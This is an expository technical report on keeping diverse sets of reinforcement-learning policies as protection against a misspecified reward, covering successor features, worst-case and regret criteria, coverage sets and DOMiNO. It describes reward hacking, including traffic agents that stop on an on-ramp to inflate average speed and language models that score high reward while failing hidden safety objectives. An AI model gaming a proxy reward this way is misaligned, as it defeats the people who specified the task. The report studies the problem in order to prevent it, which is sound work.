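# Diverse policy sets as protection against a wrong reward

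## Rewards, proxies and policies as vectors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The reward is usually the only description of the task the agent gets, and it is hard to write one that captures everything people want. When the written reward differs from what people want, training can produce an agent that scores very well but behaves badly. One proposed protection is to keep many policies instead of one, where a policy is a rule for how the agent acts in each situation. These policies all score well on the written reward but behave differently, in the hope that at least one of them also does what people want. Judging whether this would work requires a way to describe a policy without reference to any particular reward.

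### A policy's value as a dot product

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state. The value of a policy is the average discounted sum of rewards it collects. Multiplying this value by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average reward per step, which is easier to interpret.

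The same value can also be computed from how often the policy takes each action in each state, again discounting later visits. The table of these frequencies is the policy's state-action occupancy, μ(s, a). The value is the sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, the form used in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). This form separates the policy's behavior, μ, from the reward the designer specified, R. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) points out that when there are finitely many states and actions, the occupancies of all possible policies fill a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in that space, and an optimal policy is a point of the polytope that lies farthest in that direction.

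Occupancy needs one number for every state and action, which is too many outside toy problems. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a shorter description. Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few measurable features, r = w · φ, where φ lists the features and w their weights. The weights do not change over time, so they come out of the sum:

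value = E[w·φ₁ + γ w·φ₂ + γ² w·φ₃ + …] = w · E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] = w · ψ

The vector ψ holds the policy's successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. Assuming that the reward is linear in the features is restrictive only because we fix a short list of features before anyone knows the right reward. If we could choose the features freely, any reward would be linear in them, since we could make the reward itself a feature or give every transition its own feature, in which case ψ is a table of discounted transition counts.

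A household robot might have two features, one that equals 1 on each step when it cleans a room and one that equals 1 on each step when it breaks something. In this example, γ is 0.9. Policy A cleans on every step and breaks something on every second step, starting with the first. Policy B spends the first step putting fragile things away, then cleans on every step and breaks nothing. With the factor 1 − γ = 0.1, A's cleaning total is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1, and its breakage total is 0.1 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …) = 0.526. B misses only the first step of cleaning.

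| Policy | ψ (cleaned, broken) | Value if w = (1, 0) | Value if w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.526) | 1 | 0.474 |
| B | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Once both vectors are known, evaluating a policy under a new reward takes one multiplication per feature and no further training. B scores higher when the penalty for a breakage is more than 0.19 times the reward for a cleaned room.

### True and proxy rewards

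The true reward is the scoring rule that captures what people want, and usually nobody has written it down. The proxy reward is the scoring rule the agent trains on. If the household wants (1, −1) and the designer wrote (1, 0), the proxy ranks A first and the true reward ranks B first. Reward misspecification is any difference between the two rewards that changes how policies rank. Doubling every weight is therefore not misspecification, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

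*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two rewards as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot has three rooms to clean, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic alone (true value 1) above the bedroom and kitchen together (true value 2). In this example, omitting rooms makes a proxy hackable only when the omitted rooms are together worth more than a room the proxy counts.

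Their general result is that, across all policies, including randomized ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Reversals remain even among the policies whose proxy value is within a fixed margin of the best. By contrast, for any true reward and any finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, some proxy differs from the true reward but never reverses its ranking. The designer's proxy may be a different one, though. For example, A and B make up a finite list, and (1, 0) still ranks them wrongly.

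Skalse and colleagues knew of only one earlier peer-reviewed work devoted to reward hacking, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). It reports experiments in four simulated environments: highway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxies by hand and sorted them into three kinds, which they illustrated with traffic. A misweighted proxy counts the right things in the wrong proportions, for instance by penalizing acceleration, and with it carbon emissions, too lightly relative to commute time. An ontological error replaces the intended quantity with a different one, such as using average speed instead of average commute time. A scope error measures over too small a domain. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

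In vector terms, misweighting is an error in w. Each policy's successor features still record everything that matters, so better weights would correct the ranking. The other two kinds can involve an error in φ. If no feature tracks commute time on the local streets, two policies may have the same ψ but very different true values, and any choice of weights will give them the same estimated value.

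Pan and colleagues then trained agents of increasing capability on each proxy, mostly by enlarging the neural network, and measured the true reward. The more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. The true reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly, at a size where the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. The five were one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the only scope error. This sample is too small to rank the types by danger. The proxy and true rewards were still positively correlated in most cases, so a designer who checked the correlation would have found little to worry about. The experiments varied the reward, but each run trained one policy, and none tested a set of policies.

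The problem seen in the small networks of 2022 persists in frontier language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to a set of small grid-shaped test worlds and finds that these models earn high observed reward there but do poorly on hidden safety objectives, even with no training on the task.

### Reward hacking and overoptimization

One such failure occurs in a traffic case where cars on an on-ramp must merge onto a busy highway and the learned policy controls some of the cars. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway a little. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then never had to brake for merging traffic, so the average speed rose, but the people on the ramp could not complete their commutes.

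Laidlaw and colleagues later measured performance in a version of this environment, using negative total commute time as the true reward. A base policy modelled on ordinary human driving scored −2.28 thousand. A policy trained on average speed with no restraint scored −57.38 thousand, about twenty-five times worse, and one trained directly on the true reward scored −0.93 thousand. They use the base policy as a threshold for reward hacking, which earlier definitions lacked. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations the base policy visits, and they say reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy gives a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

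Overoptimization is a narrower term. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses it for the regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. Usage varies, however. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists overoptimization among the synonyms and near-synonyms of reward hacking, whereas *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats the overoptimization of learned rewards as a special case of reward hacking. The narrow sense is worth keeping because it describes true reward that first rises and then falls, which leaves open the possibility of stopping at the peak.

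Training moves the occupancy roughly in the direction of the proxy. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward, the true reward rises too, until the path hits a face of the polytope and has to turn along it. The true reward may fall after the turn. Karwowski and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in small artificial environments, with randomly drawn true rewards and proxies at varying distances from them, and found it in 19.3% of their experiments.

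### Why training leaves one policy

Policy A is the best under the proxy, and policy B reaches 90% of A's value. Ordinary training maximizes a linear function over the polytope, and some corner always attains that maximum. By this measure B is only a worse policy than A, so there is no reason to keep it.

Training tends to break even exact ties between policies, although they score equally on the objective. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analysed a simplified learner that only picks among outcomes. If p is the probability of an outcome and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the learner's current average, then under gradient ascent the logarithm of the ratio pᵢ/pⱼ changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ. Suppose two right answers, each worth 1, have probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, and a wrong answer worth 0 has the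 remaining 0.3. The average reward is 0.7, both right answers have an advantage of 0.3, and the rate is 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03. The more common right answer gains on the other only because it was already more common. This effect weakens as wrong answers become rare, but it never reverses.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the concentration on one right answer to the objective of maximizing expected reward. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) argue more carefully that it comes from the dynamics of training, and that a reward based only on whether an answer is right does not favour it. Their account seems better, since any split of probability between the two right answers earns the same expected reward.

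They measured this narrowing by giving language models problems with several correct solutions, such as graph colourings and short programs, and using a checker to identify which solution each answer reached. For one three-billion-parameter model, training reduced the diversity of correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. Seven frontier models, tested as released, each spread their correct answers over the equivalent of fewer than 1.5 solutions, on problems with up to 355. Asking a model again produced few new solutions, though pooling the answers of two different models covered more solutions than either did alone. The reward in these tests was correct, so they don't directly test misspecification. But they show that alternatives a designer might later want will mostly be gone by the end of training unless something in the training preserves them.

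### Keeping a set

A designer who distrusts the proxy can still use a single policy and train it to be cautious. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do this by maximizing a policy's value under the worst reward that keeps a given correlation with the proxy. For the household robot, suppose the harm from a breakage could be anything from zero to the value of a whole cleaned room. A cautious designer choosing between A and B takes B, because its value is 0.9 however harmful breakages are. If nobody minds the breakages, this choice loses a tenth of the cleaning for no benefit.

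Keeping both policies postpones the decision. In *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (2021), Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues build a set of policies in advance and, once a reward is given, run the one with the highest w · ψ. Other methods train policies to behave differently from one another while keeping each one's proxy value above some fraction of the best. This report examines the proposal that either kind of set protects against a wrong reward. The proposal has two requirements.

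The first is coverage, which means that at least one policy in the set must do well under the true reward. Variety does not guarantee this. A hundred versions of policy A that clean the rooms in different orders are diverse by most measures, but they all break things.

The second is a selection signal, the information that someone uses to pick one policy from the set after training. Zahavy and colleagues can assume this signal is available because their agent observes the reward at the time of use. A designer with a misspecified proxy can't use the proxy to choose, since it would pick A again and the set would provide no benefit. The designer needs another source of information that is good enough to tell A from B, perhaps a person who watches each policy clean for an afternoon.

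## Sets built to withstand the worst-case reward

A designer might have meant any of infinitely many rewards, and it is impossible to train a policy for each, so only a few can be trained. Zahavy and colleagues choose these policies in advance so that the best policy in the set does as well as possible under the worst-case reward. They wanted agents that could switch quickly between tasks, so they assume that tasks differ only in their rewards, not in how the environment responds to actions. They also assume that every reward is a weighted sum of features the agent can observe, and that the agent sees the weights when it has to act. A designer with a wrong reward cannot count on knowing the right weights, but assuming for now that they are known makes it possible to study what the set contains separately from how anyone chooses from it.

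### The objective

In the notation of successor features, the problem is

max over sets {π¹, …, πⁿ} of [ min over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of ( max over i of w · ψⁱ ) ]

The innermost maximum is the value of the best policy in the set under a given reward w. The minimum is taken over w, and the worst-case reward for the set is the one that makes this value lowest. The outer maximum is taken over sets and gives the set with the highest worst-case value. Restricting w to the unit ball (all weight vectors of length at most 1) excludes no preferences, because multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best. The ball also contains some odd rewards, including ones under which every feature is harmful.

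Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms at the start of a run and stays there until the end. One feature equals 1 on each step in the left room, and the other equals 1 on each step in the right room. The policy of going left then has ψ = (1, 0), and the policy of going right has ψ = (0, 1). If the set holds only the first policy, the worst reward is w = (−1, 0), and the value is −1. If the set holds both, the robot can avoid a penalty on one room by choosing the other. The worst reward therefore penalizes both rooms equally. Because w can have length at most 1, each penalty is 1/√2, and the worst-case value rises to −0.71.

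### Two ways to combine policies

The innermost maximum corresponds to the set-max policy, which computes w · ψⁱ for every policy in the set and follows the highest-scoring one for the whole run. Its value equals that of the best member, so its guarantees also hold for any method of combining policies that never does worse than the best member. Picking a member at random does not meet this condition, because any chance of picking a worse member lowers the average value.

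Generalized policy improvement qualifies and usually does better. It needs successor features for each state and action: ψⁱ(s, a) is the vector of expected discounted feature totals if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy i afterwards. In every state, the agent takes the action with the highest value over all the policies in the set:

π(s; w) = argmax over a of [ max over i of w · ψⁱ(s, a) ]

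For example, a cleaning robot might start each day in the east or the west wing of a building, with equal probability. One policy earns 1 after an east start and nothing after a west start, and another does the reverse. Each averages 0.5, so set-max gets 0.5 whichever it picks. Generalized policy improvement uses the first policy's actions in the east and the second's in the west, and gets 1. Zahavy and colleagues prove that generalized policy improvement never does worse than set-max under the reward in use. If that reward is wrong, however, it makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

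### Worst-case policy iteration

Searching over whole sets of policies at once is difficult, so their algorithm, worst-case policy iteration, builds the set one policy at a time.

1. Draw a random weight vector, train a policy on it, and put that policy in the set.
2. Find the worst-case reward for the current set. This is a convex problem with one unknown per feature, which standard software solves quickly.
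3. Train a new policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning method, and estimate its successor features.
4. If the new policy scores higher on that reward than the set did, add it and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the two-room example, suppose the random start produces the policy of going left. The worst-case reward is then (−1, 0). Training on it produces the policy of going right, which scores 0 where the set scored −1, so the algorithm adds this policy to the set. The new worst-case reward is (−0.71, −0.71). The robot must be in one room or the other, so every policy scores −0.71 on this reward, and the algorithm stops.

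Zahavy and colleagues prove that each added policy strictly raises the worst-case value, and that when the algorithm stops, no single further policy could raise it. The proof relies on each round having only one worst-case reward. The set already does better on every other reward, so a new policy that beats the set on the worst one raises the minimum. The worst-case reward is unique if features are never negative and every policy triggers some of them, because the worst-case value is then below zero. If two different rewards both gave that value, the reward halfway between them would give a value at least as low and have length below 1. Scaling it up to length 1 would lower the value further, which is a contradiction.

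If exactly one of d features is active on each step, as in the two rooms, no set can have a worst-case value above −1/√d. This is because one possible reward gives every feature the weight −1/√d, so the agent receives the same reward on each step whatever it does. With two rooms the limit is −0.71, and the pair of policies attains it. Zahavy and colleagues present this as an impossibility result, but it also shows a weakness of the criterion, since all policies tie under this worst-case reward and a designer who faced it would gain nothing from being able to choose among them. In an appendix they exclude such rewards by requiring the weights to average zero. More of the policies in the set then affected the result, and each concentrated more on particular items.

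A policy is active if it attains the set's worst-case value under the worst-case reward. Removing the inactive policies saves memory and leaves that value unchanged. But it is a poor way to prune a set meant to protect against an unknown reward, because an inactive policy may be the only good one under some other weighting.

### What the experiments measured

The first tests used a 10×10 grid in which an agent collects items of four classes. Each class has its own feature, and a fifth feature marks empty squares. The researchers trained each policy for 500,000 steps and estimated its successor features over another 500,000. As they added policies to the set, its worst-case value rose until it reached the theoretical limit. With ten features, the algorithm also outperformed two simpler methods, one that trains a policy on each feature in turn and one that trains policies on random rewards.

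They then drew 500 test rewards uniformly from the unit ball and measured the average value of set-max over them, repeating this with 10 random seeds. To reach an average of 0.07, worst-case policy iteration needed 2 policies and the simpler methods needed 4. To reach 0.1, it needed 4 and the simpler methods needed 7 and 9. This surprised the researchers because the algorithm is designed for the worst case, not the average.

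In this test, a reward and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn from the unit ball, so any fixed policy earns zero on average. The 0.1 comes entirely from choosing a policy after seeing the reward.

The remaining experiments used six simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of movement tasks: Acrobot, Cheetah, Fish, Hopper, Pendulum and Walker. The features were the positions and velocities that the agent observes, between 3 and 24 numbers depending on the body. The researchers ignored each task's own reward and trained every policy for two million steps on the current worst-case reward. The worst-case value improved from round to round, and the active policies looked different from one another. The policies for Cheetah, Hopper and Walker included several ways of moving and some static postures, which the researchers called yoga poses.

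These experiments varied the reward, but each used the same reward to select the policy and to score it. None trained or selected policies on a faulty proxy and then measured them on a different true reward.

### One randomized policy can match the whole set

In the household robot example from the previous section, a cleaned room is worth 1 and a breakage reduces the reward by b, which is between 0 and 1. The careful policy B earns 0.9 for every b, and policy A earns 1 − 0.526b. Keeping both policies helps when b is small, but the pair's worst-case value is still 0.9, the same as B's alone, so A adds nothing by this measure.

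Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, show that this is no accident. Let policies randomize, so that the achievable vectors ψ fill a convex polytope. For any set Π,

min over w of [ max over ψ in Π of w · ψ ] ≤ min over w of [ max over all ψ of w · ψ ] = max over all ψ of [ min over w of w · ψ ]

The inequality holds because a maximum over all policies is at least as large as a maximum over some of them. The equality follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which the two sides of such a game can move in either order without changing its value. The last expression is the best worst-case value that one policy can guarantee, so a single policy, if it may randomize, does as well in the worst case as any set could. The derivation is for the unit ball, but the theorem requires only that the possible rewards form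 a compact convex set (closed, bounded, and containing every weighted average of its members). The problem therefore remains when the plausible weights are restricted to a smaller convex range.

When the reward can be any vector in the unit ball, the worst reward for a single policy points directly away from ψ and gives the policy a value of −‖ψ‖, so the best single policy is the one with the shortest ψ. In the two-room example, that policy tosses a fair coin at the start. Its ψ is (½, ½), which has length 0.71, so its worst-case value is −0.71, the same as for the pair. Zahavy and colleagues also prove that worst-case policy iteration takes the same steps as a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for minimizing a convex function (here, the length of ψ) over a polytope. The number of rounds needed to come within ε of the optimum grows only with log(1/ε), so the procedure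 converges fast and adding more policies soon brings no benefit.

When features count events, a short ψ means that little happens. If the household robot can also sit on its charging dock all day, that policy has ψ = (0, 0) and earns 0 under every reward. No set can guarantee more, because no policy scores above 0 under a reward that penalizes both cleaning and breaking. A robot that never leaves its dock would therefore be optimal for a designer who treated every reward in the unit ball as possible.

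The argument fails if policies must be deterministic. The two-room robot can then only go left or right, so a single policy guarantees only −1, and the pair does better. Zahavy and colleagues set this exception aside because stochastic policies are common in continuous control and the constrained problems they study have stochastic solutions.

It also fails if the possible rewards do not form a convex set. Suppose the designer has narrowed the candidates to two, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The pair of policies guarantees 0.71. No single policy guarantees more than 0, because it loses under one candidate whatever it gains under the other. Filling in the rewards between the two candidates would add the zero reward, under which every policy scores 0, so the pair would no longer guarantee more than a single policy. A short list of rival specifications is a realistic form of uncertainty, so this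 exception may matter more in practice than the one about determinism.

In the first set of experiments, few policies in the final sets were active, and Zahavy and colleagues think the minimax result probably explains this. They also used the worst-case reward to try to make near-optimal policies differ in a task where a simulated walker has to stand. This produced some variety but no more after three iterations, which is one reason they prefer explicit diversity rewards.

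### Regret and average performance

The coin-tossing policy and the pair have the same worst case, but the pair can do better under other rewards. Under w = (1, −1)/√2, for example, the left room is good and the right room is bad. With the pair, the robot goes left and earns 0.71. With the coin toss, it earns 0 on average and spends half of its runs entirely in the bad room.

Regret captures this difference. A policy's regret under a reward is the value of the best possible policy for that reward minus the policy's own value. The natural definition for a set instead subtracts the value of the set's best member under that reward.

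| Policies kept | Worst-case value | Value under (1, −1)/√2 | Largest regret over the unit ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | −1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Left and right | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Coin toss | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

The pair and the coin toss also differ in average performance. If all directions of w are equally likely, the pair earns 0.45 on average and the coin toss earns 0.

The minimax theorem does not apply to regret in the same way. It needs a payoff that is convex in the adversary's choice, w, and the value w · ψ qualifies because it is linear in w. Regret compares w · ψ with the best achievable value, which is a convex function of w. Subtracting that convex function from w · ψ leaves a payoff that is concave in w, so the order of moves matters, and it helps to choose a policy after the reward is known.

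The household robot can use only A, B or a mixture of them, and b is between 0 and 1. A's largest regret is 0.426, when one breakage cancels out the value of one cleaned room. B's largest regret is 0.1, when breakages don't matter. The best single policy randomly picks A 19% of the time and B otherwise, and its largest regret is 0.081. Keeping both A and B and choosing between them once b is known gives a regret of 0, so the set is worth at most 0.081 more than the best single policy, which is not much. The value of a set depends on how strongly the plausible rewards disagree about what the agent should do.

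Work on regret under an uncertain reward is older than the work on successor features. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, look for one policy f that minimizes the largest regret over a range R of feasible rewards:

min over f of [ max over r in R of ( max over g of r · g − r · f ) ]

Here f and g are occupancy vectors, so r · f is the value of f under r. The inner search finds the reward r under which some rival policy g beats f by the most. If that gap is δ, no policy can beat f by more than δ under any feasible reward. Maximizing the worst-case value doesn't guarantee this, and Regan and Boutilier consider it too conservative because it guards against rewards under which every policy does badly. A policy has regret only if another policy would have done better under the same reward.

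They compared the two criteria on 20 randomly generated problems with 10 states and 5 actions. The true reward for each state and action was hidden within an interval, which they narrowed by asking yes-or-no questions about the reward. Policies chosen by regret came much closer to the true optimum than policies chosen by worst-case value. The same held in a simulated problem of allocating computing resources among servers. The reward was uncertain in these tests, but the true reward always lay inside the stated intervals, and each method produced a single policy at a time.

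*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also uses regret to train a single policy, but the uncertainty is over environments rather than rewards. It concerns agents that learn a proxy goal because it agrees with the true goal in nearly all of their training levels. An adversary selects levels on which the agent's regret is high. In most of the experiments, the few levels where the two goals conflict came up more often this way than under random sampling. In one environment, where the agent looks for cheese, agents trained with the regret-based methods learned the true goal even when only 1% of levels distinguished it from the proxy. However, the adversary measured regret by the true goal, which a designer cannot do when the written reward is wrong.

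### Nondominated policies and convex coverage sets

A set of policies has zero regret only if it contains an optimal policy for every reward considered possible. A policy that is optimal for at least one of these rewards is called nondominated. For the household robot, A is optimal when b is below 0.19 and B is optimal when b is above it, so both are nondominated. The charging dock policy is nondominated only if cleaning itself might be worth nothing or be harmful.

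The number of nondominated policies determines whether keeping them all is practical. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) reports counts for randomly generated problems. With a two-dimensional reward, the average count rose from about 3 in problems with 4 states to about 11 in problems with 64. The dimension of the reward affected the count far more than the number of states did. All the problems below had 64 states.

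| Dimensions of the reward | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Faster algorithms reduce the time needed to find the policies, but not the number of policies. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, divide the space of rewards into regions, each with its own optimal policy, and move from each region to its neighbours. Their method's running time grows only in proportion to the number of policies, and it was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. In problems with 64 states, 5 actions and four-dimensional rewards, it still found an average of about 10,700 policies. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, deal with this growth by keeping only part of the set,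 which they prune and extend as information about the reward comes in.

In the problems with 10,700 policies, Regan and Boutilier's earlier method could compute the minimax regret to within 10% from an average of 56 well-chosen policies. This is the regret of a single randomized policy, though. Oh and Kim did not measure how much a person would lose by keeping those 56 and picking the best one under the true reward.

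Research on agents with several objectives uses a nearly identical object called a convex coverage set, a collection of policies that contains an optimal one for every linear weighting of the objectives. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) show that the two problems are the same if each feature counts as an objective. With a complete coverage set, set-max and generalized policy improvement are both optimal for every weighting. They call a set an ε-coverage set if its largest regret across all weightings is at most ε.

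They also bound the loss when the set is incomplete. On the per-step scale used here, generalized policy improvement loses at most twice the length of the longest feature vector, multiplied by the distance between the weights in use and the nearest weights for which the set contains an optimal policy. The loss is therefore small everywhere if the set contains optimal policies for weight vectors that cover the space of weights closely enough. But the number of weight vectors needed at a given spacing grows exponentially with the number of features, so the bound is of little use when there are many features.

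Their algorithm is more efficient than a grid. The value of the best policy in the set, plotted against the weights, forms a surface of flat pieces, with corners where the best policy changes. A and B have one such corner, at b = 0.19. The largest shortfall from the optimum is always at a corner or an extreme of the weight range, so the algorithm trains new policies only at those points, starting where an optimistic estimate of the improvement is highest. It stops when it can't improve the value at any of these points, and the coverage set is then complete.

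Alegre and colleagues compared their method with worst-case policy iteration. In Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time taken to reach it, worst-case policy iteration learned nothing new once it had solved the weighting with the lowest optimal value. Their method continued to improve over 64 test weightings, and generalized policy improvement over three of its policies reproduced the complete coverage set. In a larger world of four rooms, worst-case policy iteration led for the first five rounds, then stopped improving with a worse set than theirs. With a simulated robot arm and four targets, their method solved the problem after five rounds, while its competitors had only come close after fifteen.

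These results fit the minimax argument well. Once a set does as well as possible under the hardest reward, doing better under the others does not improve the worst-case objective. A designer who can use only a handful of policies might still prefer the worst-case method, given its early lead in the four-room world.

In these experiments, Alegre and colleagues consider only weights that are nonnegative and sum to 1. They say this loses no generality because rescaling a reward does not change its optimal policies, but rescaling cannot turn a negative weight into a positive one. To penalize breakages, the designer therefore has to supply a feature that already goes down when something breaks, just as Deep Sea Treasure supplies time as a penalty. This means someone must decide beforehand which events are bad.

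Other work tries to use fewer policies. Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, prove that a set of independent policies, each trained to favour one feature, is enough under assumptions that include a deterministic environment. The method did poorly in the four-room test, which Alegre and colleagues attribute to its design for rewards without discounting. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) adds a learned controller that combines base policies. This method needs significantly fewer base policies than generalized policy improvement to be optimal on new linear tasks, and it can solve some tasks whose rewards are not linear in the features. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) drops linear weighting and defines a set of policies that contains a near-optimal one for every social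 welfare function in a given family.

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. It builds small portfolios of models for objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. For every nonnegative weighting of these objectives, some model in the portfolio must score within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable. The score may include a penalty for straying from the original model, which is common in language-model training but absent from most of the earlier theory. The algorithm, PALM, lays a grid over the weights, trains a new model only where the existing ones cannot be shown to suffice, and then removes redundant models. Its portfolios generally came closer to the best achievable scores on held-out weightings than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights.

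Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the portfolio. With d objectives and tolerance parameters μ and α, PALM returns at most

d × (2 + (6/μ) × log(1/α))^(d−1)

models. For three objectives, with μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, that comes to about 920,000. Real portfolios are far smaller because of the selective training and the pruning, so the formula is mainly useful for showing how the cost grows: each additional objective multiplies the limit by several hundred at these tolerances.

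### What a coverage set needs from outside

A complete coverage set protects well against a proxy reward with the wrong weights, because it contains an optimal policy for the true reward however far the proxy's weights are from the true ones. This guarantee does not cover anything the features omit.

The protection can be lost when a policy is chosen from the set, because set-max with the proxy's weights returns what ordinary training would have produced. Every favourable result above depends on someone supplying the true weights, or something close to them. Kim and colleagues suggest that a developer who cannot specify weights in advance could inspect and compare the models in a small portfolio, which would replace the formula with a person's judgment of behaviour.

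Covering the entire unit ball can also go badly wrong, because the set must then include an optimal policy for w = (0, 1), the reward for breaking things. For the household robot, that policy breaks as much as it can and gives no weight to cleaning, yet it is in the set alongside A and B. Training on the proxy would never have produced it. To rule it out, the designer must either narrow the range of rewards, which requires knowing that breakages are never good, or require every policy in the set to score well on the proxy too.

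## Sets of near-optimal policies kept apart by a diversity objective

A designer who can't list the rewards that might be right may still trust the written one roughly. A policy that scores very badly on the proxy is then probably a bad policy, but one that scores slightly below the best could well be better in practice. Several methods therefore use the proxy only to set a minimum score, and make the policies that meet it as different from one another as possible. The problem is

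maximize Diversity(π¹, …, πⁿ), subject to vⁱ ≥ α × v* for every policy πⁱ

Here vⁱ is the proxy value of policy πⁱ, and v* is the best proxy value any policy can reach. The designer picks the optimality ratio, α, between 0 and 1. The policies that satisfy the constraint form the near-optimal set.

The household robot's proxy counts only cleaned rooms. Suppose the robot can also follow a policy C, which both cleans and breaks something on every step.

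| Policy | ψ (cleaned, broken) | Proxy value | Value if a breakage costs 1 | Near-optimal at α = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.526) | 1 | 0.474 | yes |
| B | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Charging dock | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | no |

The constraint excludes a robot that breaks things instead of cleaning, whereas a full coverage set had to include one. The constraint can't exclude C, because C gets the maximum score under the proxy.

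### One policy at a time

Zahavy and colleagues proposed Diverse Successive Policies in the same paper as their minimax objection to worst-case sets. The method builds the set one policy at a time.

1. Train a policy on the proxy alone and take its value as v*.
2. Compute a diversity reward from the successor features of the policies already in the set.
3. Train a new policy to maximize the diversity reward while keeping its proxy value at or above αv*.
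4. Estimate the new policy's successor features, add it to the set and return to step 2.

An older way to get variety is to reward a policy for visiting states from which an observer could tell which policy is running. Zahavy and colleagues found that this produced less variety, and they suspect that policies trained on the proxy were already easy enough to tell apart. They preferred a reward that discourages a new policy from repeating what the others do:

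diversity reward in state s = min over k of ( −ψᵏ · φ(s) )

The reward is low in states whose features resemble the usual features of at least one policy in the set. The researchers also tried averaging over the existing policies instead of taking the minimum, but then two policies with opposite successor features cancel out and have no effect on the next policy.

With only A in the set, this reward penalizes the household robot by 1 for each room cleaned and 0.526 for each breakage. Among the policies that still clean enough, B scores best. Adding B to the set doesn't change these penalties, so the third policy is B again. The method stops finding new policies because neither feature is ever negative, so the reward can only discourage activity. In the experiments with simulated bodies, the features are positions and velocities, many of which can be positive or negative.

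### All policies at once

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, replaced this with a measure of distance and trained all the policies together. DOMiNO stands for Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality. Its basic objective is

½ × sum over i of [ min over j ≠ i of ‖ψⁱ − ψʲ‖² ]

Each policy contributes its squared distance from the nearest other policy to the diversity objective. If the objective used the average distance between policies instead, the policies could form two distant clusters and still score well.

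A learning algorithm needs a reward for each step, while this objective depends on behaviour over a whole run. Because ψⁱ totals the features the policy meets, visiting a state-action pair slightly more often moves ψⁱ in the direction φ(s, a), and this changes ½‖ψⁱ − ψʲ‖² at the rate φ(s, a) · (ψⁱ − ψʲ). DOMiNO uses that rate as the diversity reward:

diversity reward for policy i = φ(s, a) · (ψⁱ − ψʲ), where j is the nearest other policy

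The reward shifts as the policies move apart, so the agent keeps a running average of each policy's features and recomputes it throughout training.

In the household example, A is the nearest policy to both B and C. Since ψᴮ − ψᴬ = (−0.1, −0.526), B loses 0.526 for each breakage and learns to protect the household's belongings. Since ψᶜ − ψᴬ = (0, 0.474), C earns 0.474 for each breakage and learns to destroy the belongings. The same rule produces both behaviors because moving away from A in either direction increases the distance.

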